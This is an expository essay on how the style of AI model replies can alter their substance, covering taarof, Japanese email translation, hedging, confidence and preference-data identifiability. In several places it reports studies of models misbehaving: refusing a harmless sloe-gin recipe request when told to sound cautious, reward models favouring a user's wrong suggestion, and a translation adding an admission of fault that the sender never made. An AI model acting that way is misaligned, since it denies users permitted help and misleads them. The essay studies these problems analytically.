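In *Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Failure* (1983), Jenny Thomas distinguished how to ask from whether to ask. Pragmalinguistic failure happens when the hearer takes a speaker's words to have a different force from the one intended. A Russian speaker who is asked "Is it a good restaurant?" may answer "Of course", because the Russian equivalent, *konechno*, is an ordinary warm yes. An English hearer may think the answer implies that the question was stupid.

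Sociopragmatic failure happens when two people judge a situation differently. They may disagree about how much a request imposes, who has authority over whom, or which subjects are private. For example, a visitor who asks a new acquaintance what they earn may give offence even if the question is perfectly worded.

Thomas thought teachers could correct pragmalinguistic failure much as they correct grammar, but should take more care with sociopragmatic failure because it involves students' beliefs as well as their knowledge of the language. This distinction is close to the one between style and values. An assistant that sounds brusque in Polish-accented English needs better phrasing, while the earlier disagreement over whether to mention a user's drinking is sociopragmatic.

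The distinction between pragmalinguistic and sociopragmatic mistakes does not exactly match the one between style and values. A pragmalinguistic mistake can change the message, as with "quite", and so go beyond style. Some sociopragmatic mistakes are errors of fact, such as not knowing that the person you are talking to is the director. Thomas described the two kinds of mistake as lying on a continuum with a grey area in the middle.

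### Taarof

In Persian taarof, a system of ritual politeness, people often say something other than what they mean. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. An Iranian passenger understands that the driver is only being courteous, but a foreigner may believe the fare is waived and, politely by their own standards, thank the driver and get out. The working test for style therefore depends on the reader, since the same words lead the two passengers to different beliefs about the fare.

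*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models from 2024 on 450 role-play scenes of this sort. In 70% of the scenes, Persian norms call for taarof, such as declining the boss's first offer of coffee. In the rest, taarof would be out of place, as when a chief executive turns down a special tea that an employee has brought for everyone. Another model, GPT-4, checked each answer against the expected behaviour and agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

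| Who answered | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models' high scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence that they understand taarof, since a model that always took words at face value would also do well there. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what Persian norms call for. A developer who used that classifier to measure style would have missed the model's failure to follow those norms.

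When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, all five models scored higher, with DeepSeek V3 rising from 36.6% to 68.6%. The English scores evidently understated what the models had learned about taarof. But the scenes cast the model as a passenger, an employee or a host, so the results don't show whether Iranian users want an assistant to practise taarof with them, and some may prefer to skip it when they need help with something like a tax form.

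### Translating emails into Japanese

Researchers often measure a model's cultural fit by giving it a questionnaire about values and comparing its answers with national averages. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) point out that a model could endorse respect for hierarchy on such a questionnaire and still write a blunt email to a manager. They therefore studied the wording of emails, having GPT-4.5 translate five from American English into Japanese. Each was from a subordinate to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a note of thanks. One prompt only asked for a translation. Another described the sender and the Japanese supervisor and asked for a respectful tone. The longest added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette.

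The researchers coded the results with a scheme that House, from the speech act project, developed with Dániel Kádár. With the plain prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added an honorific suffix. It switched to surnames when the prompt described the audience, and added job titles when the prompt included an etiquette lesson. Apologies and intensified thanks also became more common with the fuller prompts. Here too, directness barely changed as politeness increased, even though the longest prompt told the model that Japanese communication is "frequently indirect".

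Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all the translations from 1 to 7. Average appropriateness rose from 5.52 for the plain prompt to 5.72 when the prompt described the audience and 5.83 with the etiquette lesson. Describing the audience produced most of the gain, and the further gain from the lesson was not statistically significant.

Some of the added politeness also changed the content. In the English request, the sender needs two more days because a colleague has not updated a dashboard. The most carefully instructed translation added the phrase "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may read this as conventional modesty, but the sender never admitted such a failure and would probably want to know about the addition. The raters couldn't have caught the change because they never saw the English.

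### Directness as a value

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that conventions about directness reflect values, so people can't swap one for another without giving up something they care about. In work on Polish and English from 1985 onwards, she describes a Polish host who welcomes a distinguished Australian guest with "Mrs Vanessa! Please! Sit! Sit!" The host means to be warm, but in English the bare imperative sounds like an order to a dog. Wierzbicka links English speakers' avoidance of imperatives to the value they place on personal autonomy. She links Poles' readiness to press, contradict and advise to the value they place on sincerity and open feeling.

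Wierzbicka describes such values in cultural scripts to avoid importing English ideas like "politeness". The scripts are short statements built from about 60 simple words, such as "want", "good", "say" and "people", that she believes every language can express. The English script about autonomy is roughly that people think it is good if a person can do something because they want to, and not because someone else wants them to. A script for sincerity would be that it is good to tell someone what you think, even if they may feel something bad when they hear it.

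If Wierzbicka is right, a user who asks for bluntness may want more than short sentences, because they may think an assistant that softens its criticism is being slightly dishonest. Another user may dislike "Leave the job" because they think nobody should tell an adult how to live, so adding sympathy, as in "You must leave the job, I'm so sorry", would not help.

Critics object that the argument risks being circular if the only evidence that Poles value sincerity is that they speak directly. They also object that a script for "Anglo" culture covers both Glasgow and Texas, with little indication of who in those places accepts it. A simpler explanation for some of the differences is that languages have different ways of softening requests. Polish speakers can soften an imperative with a diminutive, as Wierzbicka herself observed, so they have less need of "could you". On this explanation, Polish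 and English speakers might care equally about autonomy but express that concern in different parts of the sentence.

If directness is only a convention, Polish users should be content with a well-worded English reply. If it expresses a belief in sincerity, they should object when an assistant holds back a criticism, however natural the phrasing. A developer could test which explanation is right by asking people to rate both replies that leave the criticism out and replies that include it gently. Wierzbicka's account seems most convincing for acts such as volunteering criticism or advice, where the speaker decides whether to say something at all, and least convincing for the grammar of asking someone to sit down.

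### Scale use

People's ratings reflect their habits in using a scale as well as their opinions. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and some favour the ends of the scale, which they call extreme responding. These habits also vary between countries. Chen, Lee and Stevenson found in 1995 that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint of a scale more often than North American students did, and that students in the United States were the most likely to choose the extremes. The differences were small, and in that study they did not change the comparison of national averages.

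The usual remedy is within-person standardisation, which Machino and colleagues also used. The researcher subtracts each person's average from each of their ratings, then divides the result by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. In this invented example, three people rate the same four replies from 1 to 100.

| | Gentle | Blunt | Long | Short | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
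| **Rater A** | 90 | 30 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 22.4 |
| **Rater B** | 80 | 50 | 70 | 60 | 65 | 11.2 |
| **Rater C** | 61 | 58 | 60 | 59 | 59.5 | 1.1 |
| **All three, standardised** | 1.34 | −1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 1 |

In the raw scores, B seems to like the blunt reply much more than A does. After standardisation their scores are identical, which is right if B merely avoids the ends of the scale. But C, who may hardly care which reply they get, ends up with the same scores too. Standardisation hides whether a rater is cautious or indifferent, and whether they like every reply more than other people do. Schwartz recommends a milder correction for his values questionnaire, which is to subtract each person's average without dividing by the spread.

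Asking people to choose between two replies avoids most of the problem of differing rating habits, since there are no high or low numbers to favour. The problem returns if the options run from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

When a questionnaire uses several items to measure one attitude, researchers can check whether it works in the same way in each country. This property is measurement invariance. The usual model for person $i$'s answer to item $j$ in country $g$ is

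$$x_{ij} = \tau_j^{g} + \lambda_j^{g}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the person's underlying attitude, such as a liking for directness, $\lambda$ is how strongly the answer responds to it, $\tau$ is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give on average, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. There are three main levels:

- **Configural invariance:** the same items go together in each country. This fails if agreeing that a reply "gets to the point" goes with calling it honest in one country and rude in another.
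- **Metric invariance:** the $\lambda$ values are also equal, so researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age.
- **Scalar invariance:** the $\tau$ values are equal as well, so people with the same attitude give the same answers on average. Only then can researchers compare national averages.

To test these levels, researchers fit the model to all the groups at once and see whether forcing the values to be equal makes the fit much worse. This method, multigroup factor analysis, works for any groups. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, applied it to 170 people judging hate speech. Their questionnaire broke the judgment into statements such as "This post encourages violence" and "This post shows intolerance", so it could show that two people who disagreed about a label agreed about the violence but not about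 the intolerance.

The test cannot detect acquiescence that raises every answer in one country by the same amount, such as one point. The data look exactly as they would if people there held the attitude more strongly, and collecting more data cannot separate the two explanations. Mixing in items with the opposite meaning helps, because someone who agrees with both "I like blunt replies" and "I dislike blunt replies" is showing a habit of agreeing.

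Anchoring vignettes correct for differences in rating habits by giving everyone the same examples to rate. Suppose a rater in Osaka gives an assistant 8 out of 10 for bluntness, and a rater in Berlin gives it 5. They also rate the same two sample replies, which the Osaka rater scores 6 and 9 and the Berlin rater scores 3 and 6. Both have placed the assistant between the two samples, so the three-point gap is not evidence that they disagree about how blunt it is. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues used vignettes to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents seemed to have more say than Mexican respondents in the raw answers, but less after the correction.

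Vignettes work only if people rate the examples by the same standard they use for everything else, and if the examples mean the same thing in each country. The second condition is hard to meet when the examples are samples of wording. British and American readers would understand a sample reply containing "quite" differently, so researchers need to check word meanings before using vignettes to correct for differences in how people use rating scales.

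### From a country to a person

Even a real difference between national averages does little to predict what any one user prefers. Suppose that how much people like directness follows a bell curve in two countries, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart, a sizeable gap for a survey. If you picked one person at random from each country, the person from the "direct" country would like directness more only about 64% of the time. An assistant that used nationality to judge which of the two preferred more directness would be wrong for more than a third of such pairs.

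Values also overlap between cultures. In 2011, Fischer and Schwartz compared value surveys from dozens of countries and found far more disagreement within countries than between them for most values. Hofweber studied requests in business emails written in English as a shared language and found that employees with more power made more direct requests, but that this pattern varied with the sender's gender and linguistic background. In the taarof study, heritage speakers, who had Iranian roots, gave the expected answer only 60% of the time, and native speakers departed from it in nearly a fifth of cases.

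Tenzer and colleagues suggest that software could offer cultural profiles, such as "Japanese workplace", which users should be able to see and select. This makes sense for an email, because the profile describes the recipient, whom the sender may know little else about. It would be a mistake to apply the same profile to the sender's conversations with the assistant merely because the sender lives in Japan. They may have chosen to write in English to avoid *keigo*, the formal honorific speech expected in Japanese offices.

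## Hedging, bluntness and refusal: where manner changes substance

In the Japanese email translations, a request for more politeness produced an admission of fault that the sender had never made. Instructions that seem to be about manner can also change substance within one language. A model told to "sound more confident", "be gentler", "stay neutral" or "be warmer" can comply by changing what the user learns, what it recommends or what it will help with.

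### Kinds of hedge

Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, argued that sentences can be true to a degree. On this account, a hedge changes the claim. For example, people accept that a penguin is "sort of a bird" but not that a robin is, because a robin is fully a bird.

Other hedges don't change the claim itself. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied doctors in a children's intensive-care unit and distinguished approximators from shields. A doctor who describes a baby's feet as "sort of blue" is using an approximator, which changes the colour reported, while one who says "I think the feet are blue" is using a shield, which weakens only the doctor's commitment to the claim.

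Like approximators, most shields change the substance of a message as well as its style. In *Hedged testimony*, Peter van Elswyk compares "The corgi splooted" (lay flat with its legs stretched out) with "The corgi splooted, I think". Both report the same event, but the speaker commits less firmly to the second, so a listener has less reason to believe it. A hedge is only a matter of style if readers don't take it as a sign of doubt.

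| Plain | Hedged | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The flat is 60 square metres. | The flat is about 60 square metres. | The size claimed |
| Your lease ended in May. | I think your lease ended in May. | How likely it is that the lease has ended |
| Your lease ended in May. | I'm afraid your lease ended in May. | Only the delivery |

A list of hedging words isn't enough to identify the purpose of a particular hedge. In *Writing without conviction?*, Ken Hyland examined 26 molecular biology articles and found that writers hedge to be precise, to be cautious and to show deference to colleagues. "These results suggest" may mark a real gap in the evidence or leave other biologists room to disagree, and often it does both.

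### From "probably safe" to "safe"

Suppose a user asks about some mushrooms, and takes "probably safe to eat" to mean an 85% chance of safety and "safe to eat" to mean 99%. Deleting "probably" then cuts the stated risk of poisoning from 15% to 1%. Whether that affects the user's decision depends on the stakes. If a safe meal is worth $b$ to the user and poisoning would cost them $l$, eating is worthwhile when the probability of safety $p$ satisfies

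$$p\,b > (1-p)\,l, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{l}{b+l}$$

If poisoning is 30 times as bad as the meal is good, eating the mushrooms is worth the risk only when the probability that they are safe is above 30/31, or about 97%. The user should eat them after reading "safe" but not after reading "probably safe".

Some researchers still describe such changes as tone. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) presents a method for making a reply's wording match a target level of confidence. Its prompt tells the rewriting model to preserve the meaning because "we are only adjusting the tone". But the method chooses hedges by the range of confidence each is likely to convey, which would have little point if hedges didn't affect what readers believe. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) likewise uses the term "stylistic variants" for versions of an explanation worded with "might", "likely"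 and "definitely". Swapping those words is a sensible way to test how wording affects trust, but it changes what the explanation claims.

A rewriting model may also take a hedge to mean a different probability than the reader does. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) had small models choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a prize whose odds were described only in words, then estimated the percentage at which each model switched from one option to the other. For "likely", it was about 58% for a Mistral model, 42% for a Llama model and 5% for a Qwen model. Larger models may well be more consistent, but readers also differ substantially in how much doubt they read into a hedge, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) acknowledges.

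Hedges can also disappear without anyone asking for their removal. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models repeatedly rewrote two texts about artificial sweeteners, one hedged and one assertive. After about a hundred rounds, the hedged text had become more assertive and readers' average trust in it had risen from 3.56 to 4.30. Trust in the assertive text rose even more, from 3.19 to 4.36, so lost hedges can't fully explain the rise in trust.

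### Confident wording and perceived accuracy

The classic experiment on confident wording is by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each reply, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. These are the shares of replies with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

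| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative replies, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 replies in each style, so their percentages are rough, but the crowdworkers' bias is large. The cautious replies were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer factual claims, so the instruction had changed their content as well as their tone. In a separate set of ratings, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. That could mean people like assertive replies, or that good replies seem assertive.

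Length has a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to use only a model's explanation to estimate the chance that its answer was right. People overestimated the accuracy of the models' ordinary answers, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the explanation's wording matched the model's internal confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer.

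More recent work suggests that an assistant doesn't need to sound emphatic to be believed. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people the opening of a model's answer to a hard trivia question, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. On average, people relied on strongly worded answers 65% of the time. Earlier work by the same group found that people rely on plain statements even more, so removing a hedge may be enough to make people rely on an answer. Japanese-speaking participants were more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so a faithful translation of "I think" into Japanese may convey less doubt than the original.

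Readers sometimes miss tentative wording. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants rated replies as confident even when they used wording like "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". Perceived confidence also depends on the speaker. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* describes research by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same response.

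Developers could display confidence separately from the reply, but such labels have their own problems. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people each judged one chatbot answer. Those who saw some indication of confidence rated accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low, whether or not the answer was right. Interviews suggest one reason the effect was so small. Some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was correct or as how faithful the answer was to a source.

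Hedges help most when they appear only where the model is likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of an AI system placing puzzle pieces that the viewers couldn't see. With the system's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. The researchers then added precise descriptions of the pieces, and hedges on moves they knew to be wrong. People then accepted only 36% of wrong moves, and still accepted 74% of correct ones. When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty instead, people deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions, because that uncertainty only weakly predicted which moves were wrong. A setting that added hedges to every reply, or removed them all, would be worse still, because hedges would no longer indicate where the model was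 unsure.

Reward models tend to penalise hedges even when the doubt is warranted. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, reports that they score plain statements above emphatic ones and give weakened statements negative scores. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the replies. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for added uncertainty, a capable reward model should satisfy

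$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

All five tended to prefer a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, which violates the last inequality. When the correct answer was hedged, the share of comparisons in which the models preferred it to a wrong one fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. Some penalty is reasonable, since hedging a sum needlessly is a fault. But an assistant trained with these scores would learn to remove hedges from its wrong answers too.

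### Bluntness and the hidden verdict

A user shows an assistant a plan for a café that needs 90 customers a day to cover the rent and expects 40. The assistant might reply in any of these ways:

- **Blunt:** "The café will lose money. You need 90 customers a day and you expect 40."
- **Gentle, with the verdict:** "I can see how much this means to you, and I'm sorry, but the café will lose money. You need 90 customers a day and you expect 40."
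- **Gentle, without the verdict:** "I can see how much this means to you. It might be worth another look at the customer numbers."

The blunt reply and the gentle one with the verdict differ only in style. A user who gets the reply without the verdict might sign the lease and adjust the spreadsheet later. Politeness strategies that rely on hints carry this risk, but a reply can be sympathetic and still give the verdict. The verdict's position also matters, because a reader can easily miss one sentence of criticism after five paragraphs of praise.

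Making a reply blunter can also change its message. If the arithmetic shows only that a user's planned café won't work at the proposed rent, "This is a hopeless idea" is an overstatement, because a smaller café nearby might still work. A model that makes its criticism harsher to sound candid misleads the user as surely as one that leaves the criticism out.

### Neutral tone and neutral position

If a user asks whether to support a plan to close the city centre to cars, a "neutral" answer could be one with a calm tone or one that refuses to take sides.

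| | Takes a position | Leaves it to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm** | I'd support the closure. Cleaner air matters more here than quicker journeys. | It depends on whether cleaner air or quicker journeys matter more to you. |
| **Excited** | I'd support the closure! Cleaner air matters more here than quicker journeys! | It depends on whether cleaner air or quicker journeys matter more to you! |

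The rows differ in punctuation, and the columns differ in whether the user gets a recommendation. A user who asks for a more neutral assistant might want either change. If they think an assistant shouldn't give opinions on local politics, their request is about what it is allowed to do, and calmer wording won't satisfy them.

Declining to take a position also implies that the question is open. An assistant can reasonably leave the car plan to the user because the answer depends on their priorities. But "people disagree about whether the measles vaccine causes autism" would mislead a parent, however calm it sounds, because that question is settled.

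### Refusals

A refusal combines a decision, a reason and a way of expressing them. If a user asks for a reference from an employer they never worked for, an assistant could reply "No, I won't write a false reference", or it could add that job hunting is miserable and that it's sorry to disappoint. Both replies refuse the same request for the same reason. If the assistant instead writes a cheerful cover letter and never mentions the reference, it has still refused, but the user may think it misunderstood and ask again.

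Changing the reason given for a refusal changes the message, even if the decision stays the same. "I can't answer that" might mean the assistant doesn't know, lacks a tool, or knows and won't say. A user told "I don't know" may look elsewhere, while one told "I won't help because this could hurt someone" has learned about a risk. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants saw refusals as less confident than invented answers, and adding explanations did not reliably change that. Vague wording might therefore lead users to mistake a refusal on principle for ignorance.

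An instruction about tone can also change whether a model helps. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious and uncertain, the share of replies that refused a reasonable request rose from 3.5% to 24%. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it knew little about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. Llama 2 declined to give a recipe and warned of possible danger. When told to sound authoritative, both models began explaining how to make it, so their caution did not reflect a fixed view about whether to help.

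### Warmth and endorsement

A user writes that they have stopped taking their antidepressants because they feel better. "I'm glad you're feeling better" is kind, and the assistant can follow it with a warning that stopping suddenly may cause withdrawal symptoms. "I'm so proud of you for trusting yourself" is also kind, but it approves of the decision, so a warning after it would sound half-hearted.

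We can tell kindness from endorsement by asking whether a reply would still fit if the user had made the opposite choice. If a user stops taking their tablets and feels better, "I'm glad you're feeling better" would also suit someone who felt better and kept taking them, whereas "You were right to stop" endorses the decision to stop.

Endorsement doesn't require warmth either. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could otherwise answer correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The questions had definite answers, and agreeing with the user offered no comfort. Sycophancy is therefore a separate problem from a friendly tone, although training a model to be warm may affect both.

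### Is any style free of values?

Someone could object that style always expresses values. A person who wants blunt replies may believe that adults deserve candour, and a person who wants gentle ones may believe that nobody should cause needless hurt. If Wierzbicka is right that directness can express a belief in sincerity, a developer who lets users choose between blunt and gentle replies is letting them choose between moral outlooks, even if the setting is labelled "tone".

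The objection is right about people's reasons, but it doesn't follow that the replies differ in substance. Two doctors may tell a patient to stop smoking, one brusquely because she respects his intelligence and the other softly because she pities him. Their manners express different values, and the patient may care a good deal which doctor he sees, but he gets the same advice from both. A feature of a reply can likewise express a value without changing what the assistant claims, advises or refuses, and it then counts as style on the definition used here.

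Someone who wants bluntness because they value candour usually also wants the assistant to mention problems that a gentler one might let pass, which is a preference about warnings. Manner can also convey a view of the user, as when a Japanese sentence ending places them above or below the speaker. The user may resent that even if every fact and recommendation stays the same. A stylistic feature can therefore matter to the user, and calling it stylistic doesn't settle who should control it.

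### A four-part test

To check whether a change of manner has changed the substance, a developer can show each version of a reply to different readers and ask them what probability, recommendation, warnings and permission it gives. For example, a user with a sore back who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure might ask about ibuprofen.

- **Careful reply:** "One dose is probably fine, but take paracetamol instead if you can. Ibuprofen can strain the kidneys when you combine it with lisinopril. Don't take it for more than a day or two without asking a pharmacist."
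- **Chatty reply:** "Good news, ibuprofen is fine with lisinopril! Paracetamol works too, so pick whichever you like and keep taking it while your back hurts. Feel better soon!"

| Part | Question for the reader | Careful reply | Chatty reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated probability** | How likely is it that one dose is safe? | Likely | Almost certain |
| **Recommendation** | Which painkiller should the user take? | Paracetamol | Either |
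| **Warnings** | What could go wrong? | Kidney strain | Nothing mentioned |
| **Permission** | How long may the user take ibuprofen without asking anyone? | A day or two | As long as the pain lasts |

The chatty reply fails all four parts, though it answers the same question and mentions the same drugs. Adding "Sorry about your back!" to the careful reply would have made it friendlier, and it would still have passed. The questions should be separate because a reader asked only whether two replies "mean the same" may overlook a missing warning. Each reader should see only one version, since someone who has read both can use one to fill gaps in the other. The readers should also resemble the intended users, because a hedge that sounds like doubt in English may be read as courtesy in Japanese.

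Probability is the hardest part to score because readers of the same sentence will give different numbers. The developer can decide in advance how large a gap to accept between the two versions, then compare their averages. A shift from 85% to 90% hardly matters for a forecast of rain, but the acceptable gap is much smaller for a claim about a drug or a wild mushroom, especially near the probability at which a sensible person would change their mind.

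## Why a choice between two replies does not reveal its reason

In the four-part test, readers say what they learned from a reply. Preference data record only which reply each person chose. The four replies to the user with the ailing father are simple enough that we can work out exactly what such a record can establish.

### One pair, several explanations

Let $G$ be +1 for a gentle reply and −1 for a blunt one, and let $F$ be +1 for advice that favours family duty and −1 for advice that favours the user's career. Suppose a person scores each reply as

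$$r = aG + bF$$

where $a$ is how much they like gentleness and $b$ is how much they like family-first advice. A negative weight means that they prefer the opposite.

Now suppose every comparison is between the gentle family reply, which scores $a + b$, and the blunt career reply, which scores $-a - b$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the first reply (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other reply's) equal the difference between the scores, which is $2a + 2b$.

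Someone who picks the gentle family reply 88% of the time has log-odds of about 2, so $a + b = 1$. That result fits someone who cares only about tone, someone who cares only about the advice, and someone who leans towards career but likes gentleness enough to accept family advice. To tell these people apart, the developer needs the crossed pair, which sets the gentle career reply against the blunt family reply and has log-odds of $2a - 2b$.

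| Person | $a$ | $b$ | Picks gentle family over blunt career | Picks gentle career over blunt family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cares only about tone** | 1 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| **Cares only about advice** | 0 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| **Cares equally about both** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 50% |
| **Loves gentleness, leans towards career** | 3 | −2 | 88% | Over 99% |

If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the log-odds for the original and crossed pairs, then $a = (L_1 + L_2)/4$ and $b = (L_1 - L_2)/4$. Two kinds of pair are therefore enough to find $a$ and $b$, provided that the person's tastes add up in this way and someone can write a crossed reply that sounds natural.

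### When the taste for gentleness depends on the advice

Tastes often don't add up so neatly. Plenty of people want gentleness only when the advice is unwelcome, and are happy with "Leave the job" if they were hoping to hear it. An extra term allows for this:

$$r = aG + bF + cGF$$

The product $GF$ is +1 for both replies in the original pair and −1 for both replies in the crossed pair. The extra term therefore cancels out of both comparisons, and the developer cannot learn $c$ from any number of choices within those pairs. The developer also needs pairs whose replies give the same advice in different tones.

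The table compares two people who like family-first advice equally ($b = 0.5$), so career advice is unwelcome to both. One likes gentleness a little with any advice ($a = 0.5$, $c = 0$), while the other likes it only with unwelcome advice ($a = 0.5$, $c = -0.5$).

| First reply against second | Log-odds of the first | Always likes gentleness | Likes it only with unwelcome advice |
|---|---|---|---|
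| **Gentle family, blunt career** | $2a + 2b$ | 88% | 88% |
| **Gentle career, blunt family** | $2a - 2b$ | 50% | 50% |
| **Gentle family, blunt family** | $2a + 2c$ | 73% | 50% |
| **Gentle career, blunt career** | $2a - 2c$ | 73% | 88% |

A developer who had only the first two rows might soften every reply, which would not help the second person when the advice is welcome. Pairs that share a tone and differ in advice would also give $c$ by the same arithmetic, but they test the effect of tone less directly.

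Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, expect that effects usually don't simply add up. In their example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so no single weight on conciseness suits both tasks.

### What more data cannot fix

With 100 choices between the gentle family and blunt career replies, the measured share of 88% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 choices, the error falls to about 0.3 points. The developer then knows $a + b$ ten times more precisely, but $a$ alone could still be any number. This is a failure of identification. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) defines a quantity in the model as identified if the choice probabilities determine it, regardless of how hard it is to estimate in practice.

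Training still picks values for $a$ and $b$. If it penalises large weights by adding $a^2 + b^2$ to the loss, as many methods do in some form, it will settle near $a = b = 0.5$. The model will then predict an even split on the crossed pair, which is wrong both for people who care only about tone and for people who care only about advice. Testing the model on new comparisons of the original kind wouldn't expose the mistake, because it predicts those as well as any model could.

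Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each comparison like a medical trial, in which the prompt and two replies are the treatment and the choice is the outcome. They list assumptions that would let a developer predict how people would choose if the replies had different features:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the person would make if shown that pair.
- **No confounding:** nothing unrecorded affects both which replies people see and which they like.
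- **Latent sufficiency:** the features in the model capture everything about the prompt and replies that affects the choice.
- **Latent positivity:** every combination of features has some chance of appearing.

A dataset with only the original pair fails the last condition, since it never includes a gentle career reply. The set of four replies may still fail latent sufficiency. Both gentle replies are longer than the blunt ones because they include a sentence of sympathy, so $a$ could measure a liking for length. Comparing the four replies in every possible way wouldn't settle this, so the developer would have to add a long blunt reply or a short gentle one.

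In real data, features are more often partly correlated than perfectly correlated. More data do help in that case, but slowly. In ordinary linear regression with two features, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so a correlation of 0.9 requires about five times as many observations to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of this problem using UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores replies for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated a judge who gives truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters, and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the judge's choices. They then tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation between the two features as in the training pairs, and on pairs in which one feature tended to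 be high when the other was low.

| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy with the same correlation** | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| **Accuracy with a negative correlation** | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. A developer who tested only on familiar pairs would see accuracy fall by less than 2 points across the table and would miss the fall of almost 7 points on the other pairs. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third column is close to ordinary practice. Real people have more than two concerns, which probably makes the problem worse.

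Confounding arises when people rate replies to their own questions. Someone who asks whether to leave a job to care for a parent may already lean towards family, so their ratings are a poor guide to what other users would think of the same advice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some annotators judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, mostly on different kinds of prompt. When the training data paired each goal only with its own kind of prompt, the reward models predicted judgments on the other kind of prompt with less than 55% accuracy, even though the models received the goal as an input. Mixing the prompts improved accuracy, as did a model design that discouraged reliance on prompt type.

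In ordinary conversations nobody records the user's goal, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices and deliberately varying the features of replies. An explanation can help separate tone from advice in a single comparison, if the person knows why they chose that reply. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's assumptions are sufficient for identification but not strictly necessary, and weaker ones may be enough when the data come from several different settings.

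### Pooling people with different weights

Crossed pairs can still mislead a developer who pools everyone's choices without recording who made them. If half the users care only about tone ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and half only about advice ($a = 0$, $b = 1$), both groups pick the gentle family reply 88% of the time in the original pair. In the crossed pair, the tone group picks the gentle career reply 88% of the time and the advice group 12%, for an average of 50%. A population in which everyone cares equally about both ($a = b = 0.5$) produces the same 88% and 50%. When one reply has the preferred tone and the other has the preferred advice, only the divided population needs different replies for different users.

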